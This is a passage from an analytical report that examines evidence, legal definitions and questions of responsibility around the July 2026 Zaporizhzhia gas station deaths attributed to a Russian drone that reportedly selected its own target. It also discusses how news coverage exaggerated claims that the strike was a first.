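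According to Kramer, air defense commanders saw that the drones carried Nvidia computers and had no antennas, which led them to "surmise" that an autonomous AI system was guiding the drones. Kramer writes that further investigation confirmed this, presumably meaning that experts read the computers' files.

### What the Times checked itself

Ukrainian officials showed the Times reporters debris from two drones that had not exploded on impact. The reporters photographed the computer inside each drone and sent the pictures to Nvidia, which identified the computers as Jetson Orins. Nvidia had nothing to gain from finding its product in a Russian weapon, which makes its identification somewhat more credible.

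But a photograph of a computer can't show what files it contains, where the drone came down or who has handled it since, so the Times depended on Ukrainian officials for that information. There is little reason to suspect that someone put the computers into the drones after they landed, since the same modules have turned up in several other types of Russian weapons.

The experts Kramer names differ in how close they are to the evidence. Minaiev commands the city's air defenses, which gives him direct access to the finds, but he is also an officer in the army that Russia is attacking. Kramer introduces Kushnikov as a drone expert at an institute in Kharkiv, not as a member of the forensic team. Bondar works in Washington and judged the finds from there.

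### What did investigators recover from the July 6 strike?

The drone that killed Bubynets, Svirin and Karpiy exploded, so it cannot be either of the two that the reporters saw. Meduza notes that the fatal drone's wreckage does not appear in the Times article. The connection between that drone and the computers therefore depends on what Ukrainian officials say they found.

Kramer writes that a forensic team examined wreckage from the deadly strike and from others in the city, and that the debris contained Nvidia computers. He adds that the chip "in the Zaporizhzhia attack" was not encrypted. This most naturally means that investigators recovered a readable computer from the fatal drone, but other outlets read the article in different ways. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) places the computer and its readable software inside the wreckage. The Insider's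 *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) says that experts found the computers in the wreckage of other Russian drones. The Norwegian news agency NTB reports in Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) that the chips Ukraine analyzed came from drones that did not explode when they hit the ground.

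All three articles summarize the Times investigation, so they can't settle whose computer the experts read, but they do show that the published wording is ambiguous.

Data could have been recovered from the fatal drone, because memory chips are small and solid and some survive an explosion. But a drone that came down in one piece is a much easier source, and Ukraine had several. The readable computer could also have come from another drone in the group of about six that flew that day. Its files would still be useful evidence about the fatal drone, because a crew that launches six drones together probably loads the same software on all of them. Files from a drone that crashed weeks earlier would be less informative, since Russia was still testing the system and may have changed it in the meantime.

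Investigators evidently recovered some wreckage from the strike, and Kramer's account implies that the wreckage included an Nvidia computer. There seems to be no public photograph of the computer or list of the recovered parts. By contrast, when Ukraine's military intelligence agency found a Jetson Orin in a Russian Monokhrom cruise missile, it published the markings on the module, The Insider reports.

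### What would each kind of guidance leave behind?

If software did not choose the target, the drone could have reached the gas station in four ways. A pilot could have steered it by radio or through a fiber-optic cable. Someone could have loaded only a set of coordinates. Or someone could have loaded a picture of one particular tank before launch, so that the software would look only for that tank. In this last case a person would have chosen the target, much as with last-mile guidance, but before launch.

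Each of these would leave different traces in the wreckage:

| Guidance | Control antenna and radio signals | Powerful computer | Terrain images | Other traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot by radio | Yes | Not needed | Not needed | Radio receiver and video transmitter |
| Pilot by cable | No | Not needed | Not needed | Spool and kilometers of glass fiber |
| Coordinates alone | No | Only for visual navigation | Only for visual navigation | Stored coordinates |
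| Picture of one target | No | Probably | Probably | A picture of that object |
| Software that picks a target | No | Yes | Probably | A trained detector with a list of categories |

Ukrainian officials describe finds that match the last row, but most also match at least one other row. The officials have published few details.

### No antennas and no radio signals

Ukrainian officials say the drones had no antennas for communicating with an operator. This is much stronger evidence for the intact drones than for the one that exploded, because an antenna may be just a few centimeters of wire, which investigators can easily miss among fragments of foam and plywood. Those materials also let radio waves through, so a builder could hide an antenna inside the airframe, but anyone who took an intact drone apart would find both the antenna and the receiver.

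The Insider mentions only missing remote-control antennas, and calls their absence, together with the computers, "one indication" of autonomy. A drone without a control antenna could still have a satellite navigation antenna and use it to fly to coordinates. Beskrestnov said that AI Molniyas don't use satellite navigation, but he was describing the type in general.

The other evidence against a radio link is that the group of about six drones transmitted no signals. Both Meduza and dev.ua take this from the Times, and neither says who listened for signals or with what equipment. A pilot who steers by video needs the drone to transmit its camera picture constantly, so if the drones were really silent, no one was watching through their cameras by radio.

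Detectors cover only certain frequencies, so they can miss a signal. A drone that sends its video over a mobile phone network would also be hard to pick out in a city full of phones, and some of the V2Us that Ukraine recovered in 2025 carried a modem for such networks. But a modem also needs an antenna, so the two findings together are more convincing than either alone.

The radio silence of the whole group of six Molniyas also counts against the possibility that they were relaying an operator's signals to one another. Russia has steered long-range Shahed drones from its own territory this way, using radio modems, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russian Real-Time Guided Drones Destroy Home of Ukrainian EW Expert Flash*. Beskrestnov is the expert known as "Flash." A drone has to transmit to relay a signal, so the group would not have been silent if even one of the six had been doing so.

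Meduza also mentions that Russia launched the drones at the city in waves. This is weak evidence. Large waves are easier to organize without a pilot for every drone, but that is just as true of drones that fly to fixed coordinates.

### Could a pilot have used a cable?

A drone on a fiber-optic cable also has no control antenna and sends no radio signals, so the evidence so far can't rule one out. Distance can't rule one out either. Zaporizhzhia is about 14 kilometers from the front, and Ukraine's public broadcaster Suspilne reports that cable reels for drones easily reach 25 kilometers and that Russia makes them in huge numbers. Euromaidan Press reports that by July 9, three days after the strike, Beskrestnov was warning that Russia was already testing a fiber-optic version of the Molniya itself.

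A fiber-optic cable would have left obvious traces, including a bulky spool and a fiber stretching from the gas station back across the city toward the front. None of the published accounts mentions either. Beskrestnov also treated the fiber-optic Molniya as a separate model and a next step after the AI version.

The contents of the drones are stronger evidence that no pilot was steering by cable. A pilot on a cable can see where the drone is going and doesn't need stored terrain images to navigate. A Jetson Orin costs a few hundred dollars, about as much as an entire early Molniya, and it makes little sense to double the price of a cheap drone to do a job its pilot is already doing. If investigators found a computer loaded with terrain images in the fatal drone, then almost certainly no pilot was steering that drone by cable, though a drone on a cable may still have taken part in the attacks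 that day.

### The computer and the terrain images

Bondar told Kramer that the Nvidia computer "is the best proof" of Russian experiments with autonomous AI. The finds support this claim well, but it doesn't cover what the software did in the last seconds of the July 6 flight, which a computer's presence can't show.

An earlier Russian drone used a 14-megapixel camera, a Jetson module and a laser rangefinder both to recognize terrain and to identify targets, according to UNITED24 Media's *New Russian Attack Drone Hunts Targets Without GPS or Human Control*. But a designer could install a Jetson just to recognize terrain. The drone would then navigate by camera to a point on the map and hit whatever was there.

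The stored terrain images also fit that explanation. Kramer reports that someone had uploaded them to the module, whereas NTB says the drone made the images and mapping along the way, which would make them a record of where it had been. Kramer is more likely to be right, since he spoke to the officials and visual navigation requires images loaded before takeoff.

Officials have not said which area the images cover. If they show the approach to the gas station that Russia hit on July 6, they would connect the computer with that attack. If they cover the whole city, the computer could have come from any of the drones that Russia was testing there. In either case, the images are good evidence that no pilot was steering the drone, but they are not evidence that it chose its own target.

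The crash fits either explanation, since a drone flying toward a point on a map could have hit the same building. A drone also doesn't need an object detector to attack gas equipment. On the morning of April 14, months or perhaps longer before the first reports of an AI Molniya, a drone hit a gas module at a fueling station in Zaporizhzhia and started a fire. According to Khomenko's *Russian FPV Drone Allegedly Reaches Zaporizhzhia for the First Time*, it may have been an FPV drone, which a pilot flies through video goggles.

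### The list of targets

Of the reported finds, only the software points specifically to a drone choosing its own target. Ukrainian officials told Kramer that they had examined code on the computer and that it showed what types of targets the drone had been trained to recognize and attack, such as propane tanks.

They could plausibly read this, because developers often store the names of a detector's categories as ordinary text next to the trained model. On an unencrypted computer, finding them may take little skill. Detectors that anyone can download usually recognize everyday things such as people, cars and dogs, and don't normally have a category for propane tanks. If the list included one, someone had probably added it on purpose.

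Russia may have left the computer unencrypted because it relied on explosives to protect the files. A drone that blows up on impact, or when someone opens it, normally leaves little to read. Beskrestnov said that an AI Molniya shot down over Zaporizhzhia in July had a separate circuit that would blow it up when someone opened the top cover, according to Euromaidan Press. It is not known whether every test drone had this trap.

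This part of the evidence has two serious gaps. The list of categories shows what the software could look for, but it does not show that the detector was running on July 6 or that it had found a tank before the drone hit the wall. Kramer is careful to write that the target was "most likely" propane tanks.

It is also unclear whether the software was looking for propane tanks in general or for one particular tank. The phrase "target templates" in dev.ua would fit stored pictures of chosen objects, and the "specific objects" that Kushnikov mentioned to Kramer could mean either. If the computer held a picture of a particular tank at a particular station, a person picked the target before launch and the drone was not an autonomous weapon system.

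A general detector is the better explanation. Kramer writes of "types of targets," and training software on many examples is harder than necessary if it only has to find a single object. Russia was also attacking several gas stations in the city, and with a general detector its crews would not have needed a good picture of the tanks at each one. But this argument depends partly on the exact wording of officials' statements, which passed through an interview, a newspaper article and, in dev.ua's case, at least one translation. No outside expert appears to have examined the files, and Ukraine does not appear to have published them.

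### The finds before July 6

On July 1, five days before the deaths at the gas station, Beskrestnov reported on Facebook that a Molniya of this kind had attacked a Ukrainian facility. He wrote that it had no control antennas and carried "only a camera and a computer." Internetua's *Це поганий знак* (2026) quotes the post, in which he called this a bad sign. He had earlier seen the same arrangement on the V2U, and he asked readers to report similar finds to him or to military commanders.

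On July 3, Beskrestnov published a picture of the autonomous version and wrote that Russia was now using it on a mass scale in Zaporizhzhia. 24 Канал reported the post that evening, including his warning that drone detectors no longer offered protection. Zakharchenko's article for the Kyiv Post appeared at almost the same time and used the same picture, with a caption attributing the description of the drone to him. Both articles therefore rely on Beskrestnov and don't provide a second witness.

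Most of the early evidence comes from one man, Beskrestnov. He specializes in military radio technology and has good access to wreckage, but he also advises the Ukrainian government. His reports are valuable mainly because he described the antenna-less Molniya five days before the deaths of July 6, so Ukrainian officials can't have invented it to explain them.

By July 9, Ivan Fedorov had announced that police, the National Guard and interceptor crews had shot down an AI Molniya over Zaporizhzhia, the first confirmed case of its kind according to Euromaidan Press. The pictures come from a video by General Cherry, which makes the interceptors and has an interest in showing that they work. The announcement supports the view that AI Molniyas were flying over the city that week, but it isn't evidence about the drone at the gas station.

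### Doubts and the Russian response

The most detailed doubts about the autonomous Molniya appeared in Korrespondent.net's *Автономна версія "Молнії"* (2026) on July 3, three days before the strike. The article called the drone a reason for concern but not for panic, and reported that Beskrestnov himself had described his conclusions as preliminary. It also said there was no publicly confirmed mass use in the war of fully autonomous drones, meaning drones that patrol, choose a target and decide to strike on their own.

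The article suggested a more modest explanation, that the drone probably flew by itself to an area people had chosen and used computer vision to stay on course or find a type of object they had specified in advance. That is very close to what the Times later reported, so much of the disagreement is about what to call "fully autonomous", not about what the drone could do. The article also suggested that the drone might finish an attack by itself after losing its connection, but that doesn't fit a drone that had no antenna and therefore no connection.

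After August 24, some coverage went further than the evidence. According to ZN.ua's *Повністю автономний дрон-вбивця випробувано в Україні* (2026), the computer, not a human, decided to strike the gas station, but in Kramer's account people chose the station. Tu.no was more careful and attributed the claim to Ukraine in its headline.

No later technical report on the July 6 wreckage seems to be public, so for now outsiders can't check the findings. Secrecy may be part of the reason. Beskrestnov wrote on July 3 that his military colleagues would work out, without publicity, what to do about the new drones, and Russia could use a detailed report to find out what Ukraine had learned.

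Russian officials do not appear to have publicly confirmed or denied that the drone was autonomous. Russian media had repeated Beskrestnov's first report without disputing it. Lenta.ru relayed it on July 1 under the headline *Российская «Молния» атаковала цель без пилота* (2026), or "Russian Molniya attacked a target without a pilot." Life.ru, which says it receives financial support from Russia's digital development ministry, presented the same attack as a sign of progress in the Russian defense industry in *Без связи и контроля извне* (2026).

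The reports of that attack described the target only as a Ukrainian facility and mentioned no dead civilians, which made the attack easy to celebrate. On September 4, eleven days after the Times published its investigation, Lenta.ru again reported Beskrestnov's view that Molniyas use AI to find and hit targets by themselves. These articles rely on a Ukrainian adviser for their facts, so they are not Russian confirmation.

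## How much did people decide, and who answers for the deaths?

People made most of the decisions that led to the deaths of Tetiana Bubynets, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy. If the Ukrainian findings are right, software made one of those decisions when it chose an object at the gas station, and the drone crashed before reaching it.

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| What kind of object the software should look for | People, during training |
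| Which city and which gas station to attack | People, by loading the destination |
| When to launch, and with what warhead | People |
| Whether anyone could call off the attack | People, by building the drone without a radio link |
| Which object at the station to hit | Software, most likely |
| Where and when the warhead exploded | Nobody, since the drone apparently hit the wall by accident |

The people who trained the software may never have met the crew that loaded the destination. They could have trained it months earlier and far from the front, and the crew may have had no say in what it looked for. No published account names any of these people or their unit.

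Some accounts overstate the software's role. *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, says the system selected the gas station, but Kramer reported that it did not.

### Was it an autonomous weapon?

Semafor's headline called the drone "fully autonomous," while Vadym Kushnikov described it to Kramer as "a preprogrammed tool." The headline fits the last step of the attack, when no human confirmed the target. Kushnikov's phrase better describes everything before that, but it can also suggest that someone had chosen the exact target in advance, which is not how Ukrainian officials interpret the software.

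Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University who supports a ban on autonomous weapons, also said it wasn't clear to him that the drone was fully autonomous. In an interview for Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he pointed out that a person had chosen to attack gas cylinders, picked the station and decided to launch. He compared the drone to Ukrainian ones with last-mile guidance, whose operators mark a target before the drone steers itself to it. That comparison goes too far, because no operator is known to have marked a particular propane tank in Zaporizhzhia.

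The main official definitions of autonomous weapons all depend on who or what selects the target. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defined them as weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention." It added that the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target and the precise time or place of the strike. The people who launched the Molniya knew which gas station it would strike, and the time to within minutes, but they did not know which tank it would hit, so the drone fits the definition.

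The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 similarly covers weapons that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, points out in a paper on target selection that the operator has to be a person (Sari (2026)). The drone seems to fit this definition too, but the directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A lawyer for the Russian side could argue that the propane tanks at one gas station are such a group.

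States have argued over the same point in Geneva. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a UN treaty with 128 states parties, and its Group of Governmental Experts discusses autonomous weapons. The group's draft of December 2025, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text*, covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a human has set the parameters of the target, or if it is used only to destroy objects, so a drone that looks for tanks rather than people can still be a "lethal" autonomous weapon.

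The word "identify" was contentious. An earlier version had only "select and engage," according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. The longer wording is narrower because a weapon must also identify the target. The Molniya would probably still qualify, since an object detector that labels something a propane tank has identified it in the ordinary sense of the word.

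Shortly before the experts adopted their final text on September 4, 2026, their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained how he read the definition. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he distinguished a group of targets that the planners have determined, such as a particular military formation, from a category of targets within which the system decides what to attack. Under his reading, a weapon that chooses within a category is still an autonomous weapon.

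If the Russian planners had studied a photograph of the station and chosen the specific propane tanks in it, the tanks would be a group that people had determined. If the planners knew only that gas stations usually have propane tanks and left the detector to find them, the tanks were a category. Kramer's report that officials found "types of targets" in the code suggests a category, which would make the drone an autonomous weapon on the chair's reading. The directive's exception would probably not apply, for the same reason.

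In den Bosch also stressed that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. No published finding shows that the Zaporizhzhia drone's detector was running on July 6. If the drone could pick a target by itself, whether the detector was running hardly matters for the CCW definition, but it does matter for deciding who chose the object.

### What mines and missiles have in common with it

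Weapons that choose among targets are not new. Sparrow mentioned the Harpy, an Israeli drone that crews launch toward an area where they expect air defense radars. It circles until someone switches on a radar, then dives at it. He also described an American anti-ship missile that compares the ships in front of it with stored profiles and attacks the most valuable one. Even modern anti-tank mines can distinguish a tank from a tractor, and some count the vehicles passing over them so that none explodes until the whole column is inside the minefield.

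In all these cases, people choose an area and a kind of target, and the weapon then acts without further human decisions. The Molniya's users arguably had more control over it than a soldier has over a mine, because the drone flew only briefly, while a mine can explode years later under someone the soldier never imagined. The US directive doesn't apply to mines.

The Harpy searches for active air defense radars, which are almost always military equipment, so a Harpy that works properly will rarely hit a civilian object. The Molniya searched for propane tanks, which look the same whether their gas goes to taxis or to an army. Even if its detector never made a mistake, the object it steered the warhead to would nearly always be civilian.

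The ICRC wants a legal rule based on this difference. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature," such as missiles, tanks and warships. Other objects become military targets only through their use, purpose or location, which can change before the weapon arrives. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. The rule would make it unlawful to send a self-targeting drone after the fuel tanks at a gas station, regardless of who was buying fuel there. It is only a proposal for now. Earlier drafts of the experts' text contained the restriction, but the July 2026 draft did not.

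### Which laws of war apply?

International humanitarian law, also known as the laws of war, has no separate set of rules for autonomous weapons. The rules that matter most for this strike are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. The Soviet Union ratified the protocol in 1989, and Russia inherited its obligations. In 2019 Russia withdrew its acceptance of the protocol's international fact-finding commission but remained a party to the protocol.

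| Rule | Articles of the protocol | What attackers must do |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | 48, 51, 52 | Aim only at combatants and military objectives, and use no weapon that they cannot direct at one |
| Proportionality | 51(5)(b), 57(2)(a)(iii) | Refrain if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the direct military advantage |
| Precautions in attack | 57 | Do everything feasible to check the target, choose means that limit civilian harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful |
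| Review of new weapons | 36 | Determine whether the use of a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances |

The first three are also part of customary law, so they bind states that never ratified the protocol. *Legal Assessment of an FPV Drone Attack*, by Tribunal for Putin, a group of Ukrainian human rights organizations, makes this point about Article 51's ban on attacking civilians. Whether customary law also requires weapons reviews is less settled. Turkey, which is not a party to the protocol, told the CCW experts that each state should conduct such reviews according to its own obligations. Russia is a party, so Article 36 binds it in any case.

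At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the Russian delegate said that humanitarian law fully applies to weapons that use AI, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He called human control an important part of complying with that law and added that states should decide for themselves what form the control takes. Given that position, Russia can hardly defend the strike by blaming the software. It would have to say what human control there was, and the obvious answer is that people chose the gas station.

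### Can a working gas station be a military target?

A fuel station can be a military objective under Article 52(2) if it meets two conditions. Its nature, location, purpose or use must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An army's own fuel depot easily qualifies. A commercial station could also qualify if military vehicles regularly filled up there, which is plausible in a city so close to the front.

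The known victims include a student, and an eight-year-old boy was among the injured. No one has publicly offered evidence that this station was a military target. That it sold propane makes the case harder for Russia, because many ordinary cars in Ukraine run on propane, while heavy military vehicles run mostly on diesel. An attacker trying to cut off an army's fuel would more likely target diesel. Some soldiers do drive civilian cars and pickups, so this doesn't settle the matter, but the burden is on the attacker. Article 57 requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and Article 52(3) requires them, when in doubt, to presume that objects normally used for civilian purposes are civilian.

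Local air defense officials told Kramer that Russia was attacking gas stations to test its autonomous drones. If that was the only reason for choosing this one, the attack fails the second condition. Article 52 requires an advantage from destroying the object itself, but the advantage of testing new software comes from the flight. The attacker could learn just as much by destroying a propane tank on a firing range. The station would then have been a civilian object, and the people who sent a drone to it would have broken the rule of distinction before the drone took off.

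The same officials said that Russia had used the drones against military recruitment centers, which are much easier to justify as targets because they supply an army with soldiers. Russia may also have wanted both to destroy fuel at the station and to test a drone. The test would not make such an attack unlawful, but Russia would still have to show what the station contributed to Ukraine's military.

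An army may lawfully test a new weapon on a military target, but all the other rules still apply. In *Autonomous Lethal Drones*, Sari applies these rules to a reported Ukrainian test of self-targeting drones against Russian soldiers. Sari argues that if operators know there are no civilians in the area, they have already distinguished civilians from combatants, so the drones don't need to. But when the drone selects its own target, the operators can't have finished verifying that target at launch, and the duty to verify goes unfulfilled unless the software can complete the check.

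Nobody could assume that a gas station in a large city would be empty of civilians, and a propane tank detector can't identify who buys the propane. Russia would therefore have needed good information before the launch that the Ukrainian army was using this station, and a reason to think the army would still be using it when the drone arrived.

The planners of the July 6 attack could have weighed the civilian harm in advance for the station as a whole, because they knew which station they had chosen and could expect customers, staff and parked cars. By contrast, Sari considers it a problem that a drone hunting across a zone has to judge proportionality by itself, since its users don't know what it will find. The law requires a judgment about the harm the planners should have expected, so not knowing the names or number of the people at the station is no defense.

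The lack of a radio link doesn't by itself make the drone illegal, since artillery shells can't be recalled either and they are legal. But attackers must also choose the feasible means that endanger civilians least, and Russia had piloted Molniyas that could reach the city. Jamming might have stopped them, but if it didn't, a pilot would have had a chance to see people at the pumps and turn away.

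Sari also wondered why the Ukrainian test needed live warheads, when a harmless payload could have shown whether the software found its targets. It is even less clear why a test in Zaporizhzhia needed them, since Russia could have put a propane tank in a field on its own territory and recovered the drone with all its data.

An experimental drone is also more likely to be an indiscriminate weapon. Sari explains that a weapon must have a reasonable chance of hitting its intended target in the conditions in which soldiers use it. One crash into a wall doesn't show that the Molniya failed that test, since good weapons also miss. But if Col. Minaiev is right that the Russians were still looking for the system's mistakes, they could hardly have known how often it would miss among apartment buildings.

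A weapons review is partly meant to find that out. Article 36 covers the study and development of a weapon as well as its adoption, so Russia can't postpone the review by calling the drone a prototype. It is not publicly known whether Russia carried one out. In *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, a center for the law of war at the US military academy, Burak Oktenli argues that a reviewer should be able to identify the human judgment in each mode of operation before the system flies. In this drone, the last such judgment came when someone loaded the destination, so a reviewer would have had to ask what that person was supposed to know about the place.

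### Is anyone responsible?

Russia is responsible for the deaths as a state, but the responsibility of individuals is disputed. Under Article 91 of the protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and no one has to prove what a particular soldier intended.

One side thinks the people behind the attack are clearly responsible. According to an article in Small Wars Journal (2026), commanders remain legally responsible for the systems they employ, even if the chain of decisions becomes harder to reconstruct. People aimed an explosive at a civilian place, and it killed civilians there. On this view, the fact that software was meant to choose which tank to hit does little to reduce their responsibility.

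The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* proposes a general rule that would attach responsibility to the choice of a program and the choice of an area on the map, since a human can no longer approve every strike. People made both choices before the attack on Zaporizhzhia. Under this rule, whoever decided to send a program that targets propane tanks to a gas station in a city would answer for what followed.

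The other side sees a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no one can fairly be blamed. Sparrow made the argument famous in a 2007 article, *Killer Robots*. He argued that a programmer can't foresee everything a truly autonomous weapon will do, a commander doesn't control its choices, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Christof Heyns, then a UN human rights expert, later warned of a "responsibility vacuum," according to Temple Law School's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*.

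In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) applies this argument to the July 6 strike, writing that "[t]he drone operators selected a target category, not a victim" and asking who intended the deaths. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires intent and knowledge for criminal responsibility. A commander is therefore unlikely to face prosecution if a weapon kills unforeseeably while no one is watching.

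The strike is a poor example of this worry, though the worry is reasonable in general. By Castellanos-Jankiewicz's own account, people programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks at a gas station. Soldiers who shell a building or lay mines don't select a victim either, and courts don't usually require them to have had a particular person in mind.

### What difference does the wall make?

The drone killed three people without reaching its target, which at first seems to support the gap argument. The people who planned the attack didn't want the drone to hit the wall, and as far as anyone knows, the software wasn't steering for it.

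But the software's choice of a tank may have had nothing to do with the deaths, and the responsibility gap is supposed to arise because a machine made the fatal choice. If a pilot had aimed at the same tank, misjudged the turn and hit the same wall, the shrapnel would have killed the same people. Most of us would blame the pilot and the pilot's commander for attacking a gas station, and missing the tank would do little to excuse them.

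Suppose instead that the planners had used the same software but, after careful checks, sent the drone to an isolated army depot, and a fault that nobody could have expected carried it into the city, where it hit the wall. The deaths would again be the same, but it would be much harder to call anyone a criminal. Blame therefore depends mostly on people's decision to target the gas station.

Under Article 8 of the Rome Statute, intentionally directing an attack against a civilian object is a war crime, and a prosecutor doesn't have to show that the attack hit the object. If the station was civilian and the planners knew it, the crime was complete even though the drone never hit a tank.

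The deaths would be harder to prosecute. To prove an intentional attack on civilians, a prosecutor would have to show that people were the target, and the evidence suggests the target was the propane tanks. A charge of killing would depend on whether the planners meant to cause deaths or knew that deaths would follow in the ordinary course of events. Blowing up propane tanks at a working gas station makes deaths very likely, but ICC judges have required near certainty, and recklessness is generally not enough. This leaves a kind of gap in criminal responsibility, but it comes from how the law treats risk and would be just as wide for a pilot who aimed at the tank.

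The software could still matter if the detector mistook something on the apartment building for a tank. In that case, the error sent the drone into the wall, and no human chose or foresaw that particular error. The planners would still be responsible for attacking the station. They could more fairly say that they had not expected a strike on the building, though people who test unproven software over a city have reason to expect mistakes.

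### Finding the people who decided

More practically, autonomy affects the evidence of intent. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone attacks on civilians along the Dnipro River amounted to the crime against humanity of murder. Nearly 150 civilians died in the ten months it examined. Slugger O'Toole's *Why a treaty on killer robots would not stop human safaris* (2026), an article on a Northern Irish news site, points out that humans controlled those drones throughout. Human control did not protect the civilians, but it helped to show intent, because a pilot who follows an ambulance on a screen knows what it is.

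The Molniya over Zaporizhzhia transmitted nothing, so there was no video to intercept and no pilot who saw Bubynets run. An investigator has to work from what the planners knew before launch. Oktenli recommends that autonomous weapons keep unalterable records of what the sensors detected, the probability the system assigned to each detection and when it selected a target. If the recovered computer kept a crude log, it might show whether the software had identified something as a tank. Ukrainian officials haven't mentioned a log. The text that the CCW experts adopted in September no longer refers to traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

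Oktenli also lists four reasons why accountability is difficult for autonomous weapons, taken from a 2022 study by Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. The law is unsettled, some software is unpredictable, many people are involved, and a commander may be unable to foresee what the system will do. The number of people involved seems to be the most serious difficulty in this strike. The law on attacking a civilian gas station is fairly clear, and the flight was meant to cause an explosion there. But a prosecutor would have to find out who trained the detector, who picked the station, who approved the test and what each of them knew about the others' work.

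The developers may be easier to hold liable than weapons developers usually are. Someone who trains software to recognize armored vehicles can say that the army decides where to use it. That defense is weaker for someone who trains a weapon to find propane tanks, because most of the places it could be sent are civilian. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the developers knew about the plan, and they might have thought of the tanks as convenient objects for a test range.

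### Is there a criminal case?

No Ukrainian prosecutor appears to have publicly announced a case over the July 6 strike, and no suspect is publicly known. A case may still exist, since prosecutors routinely open war crimes investigations after attacks on civilians, under Article 438 of Ukraine's criminal code, and a forensic team examined the wreckage. Ukrainian courts can try Russian suspects in their absence.

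The ICC could also act. Russia isn't a member, but the court has jurisdiction over war crimes that Russians commit on Ukrainian territory. In 2024 its judges issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian military figures, including Sergei Shoigu, the former defense minister, over missile strikes on Ukraine's power grid. The charges included directing attacks at civilian objects. Those missiles had no pilots either, and the judges focused on the people in command of the campaign without needing to know who had launched them.

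A single drone strike is a much smaller matter for a court that concentrates on senior figures. It would more likely come up in a case about Russia's attacks on gas stations across Ukraine, where prosecutors could use the repeated choice of target as evidence of a plan.

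## Was this the first killing by an autonomous drone?

The Zaporizhzhia strike was probably not the first killing by an autonomous drone if soldiers' deaths count. A Ukrainian drone developer says that self-targeting drones killed Russian soldiers in a test about two years earlier, and in 2021 a UN panel described such weapons hunting fighters in Libya. Neither account includes proof that anyone died. Any victims would have been combatants, so the case for calling the strike a first is stronger if only civilian deaths count.

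The claim comes from Kateryna Bondar, who, according to Kramer, said that the gas station attack "would be the first documented case" in which a Russian drone with self-targeting AI had caused civilian deaths. Her claim covers only Russian drones, civilian victims and documented deaths. Within days, several news outlets made a broader claim by leaving out at least one of these limits.

### How the claim grew in the headlines

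Semafor left out the word "civilian" and wrote of the "first Russian-inflicted deaths without a human in the loop." Taken literally, that is false, because Russian landmines have killed many people in Ukraine and nobody confirms a mine's target before it explodes. CNN Brasil left out both "civilian" and Russia, reporting that, according to the Times, this was the first time AI-operated equipment had killed people.

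The title of a Moscow Times opinion article, Dubow's *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (2026), makes one of the broadest claims that this was a first. The Italian newspaper la Repubblica made a similarly broad claim in a headline meaning "the first humans killed by a drone commanded by AI," which a news aggregator reposted as Zazoom's *Ucraina i primi umani uccisi da un drone comandato dall’IA* (2026). The summary below that headline limits the claim to civilians in Ukraine. It also describes a military robot opening fire on people, although the drone carried a warhead, not a gun.

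*The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) called the strike apparently the war's first documented case of a fully autonomous weapon choosing its own target, without limiting the claim to deadly strikes. That can't be right if Ukrainian officials are correct that Russia had been testing the Molniya over the city since May. Lenta.ru had relayed Serhii Beskrestnov's report of an attack by a pilotless Molniya on July 1.

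Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* makes the most careful of the wider claims, saying the deaths "could be" the first reported civilian deaths caused by a completely AI-driven system in this war. That claim covers Ukrainian drones as well as Russian ones, and no known case contradicts it.

Other outlets had already announced a first such killing. In June 2026, Wilkins wrote in *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers* that the Ukrainian test had caused the "first confirmed death" from a fully autonomous weapon. In 2021, Live Science published *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*.

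### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Libyan case rests on a few sentences in the UN's 548-page *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), which is mainly about violations of the UN arms embargo. The report describes how Libya's UN-recognized government, with Turkish help, drove the forces of the eastern commander Khalifa Haftar away from the capital, Tripoli, in 2020.

The panel wrote that Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2." The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish attack drone with four rotors. The panel said the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to the people who launched them.

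The word "or" makes this hard to use as evidence of a killing. Turkey had also supplied larger armed drones, which people fly remotely, and the passage doesn't identify which weapon hit which convoy or describe any particular attack by Kargu-2. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) pointed out that the panel hadn't specified whether anyone was killed.

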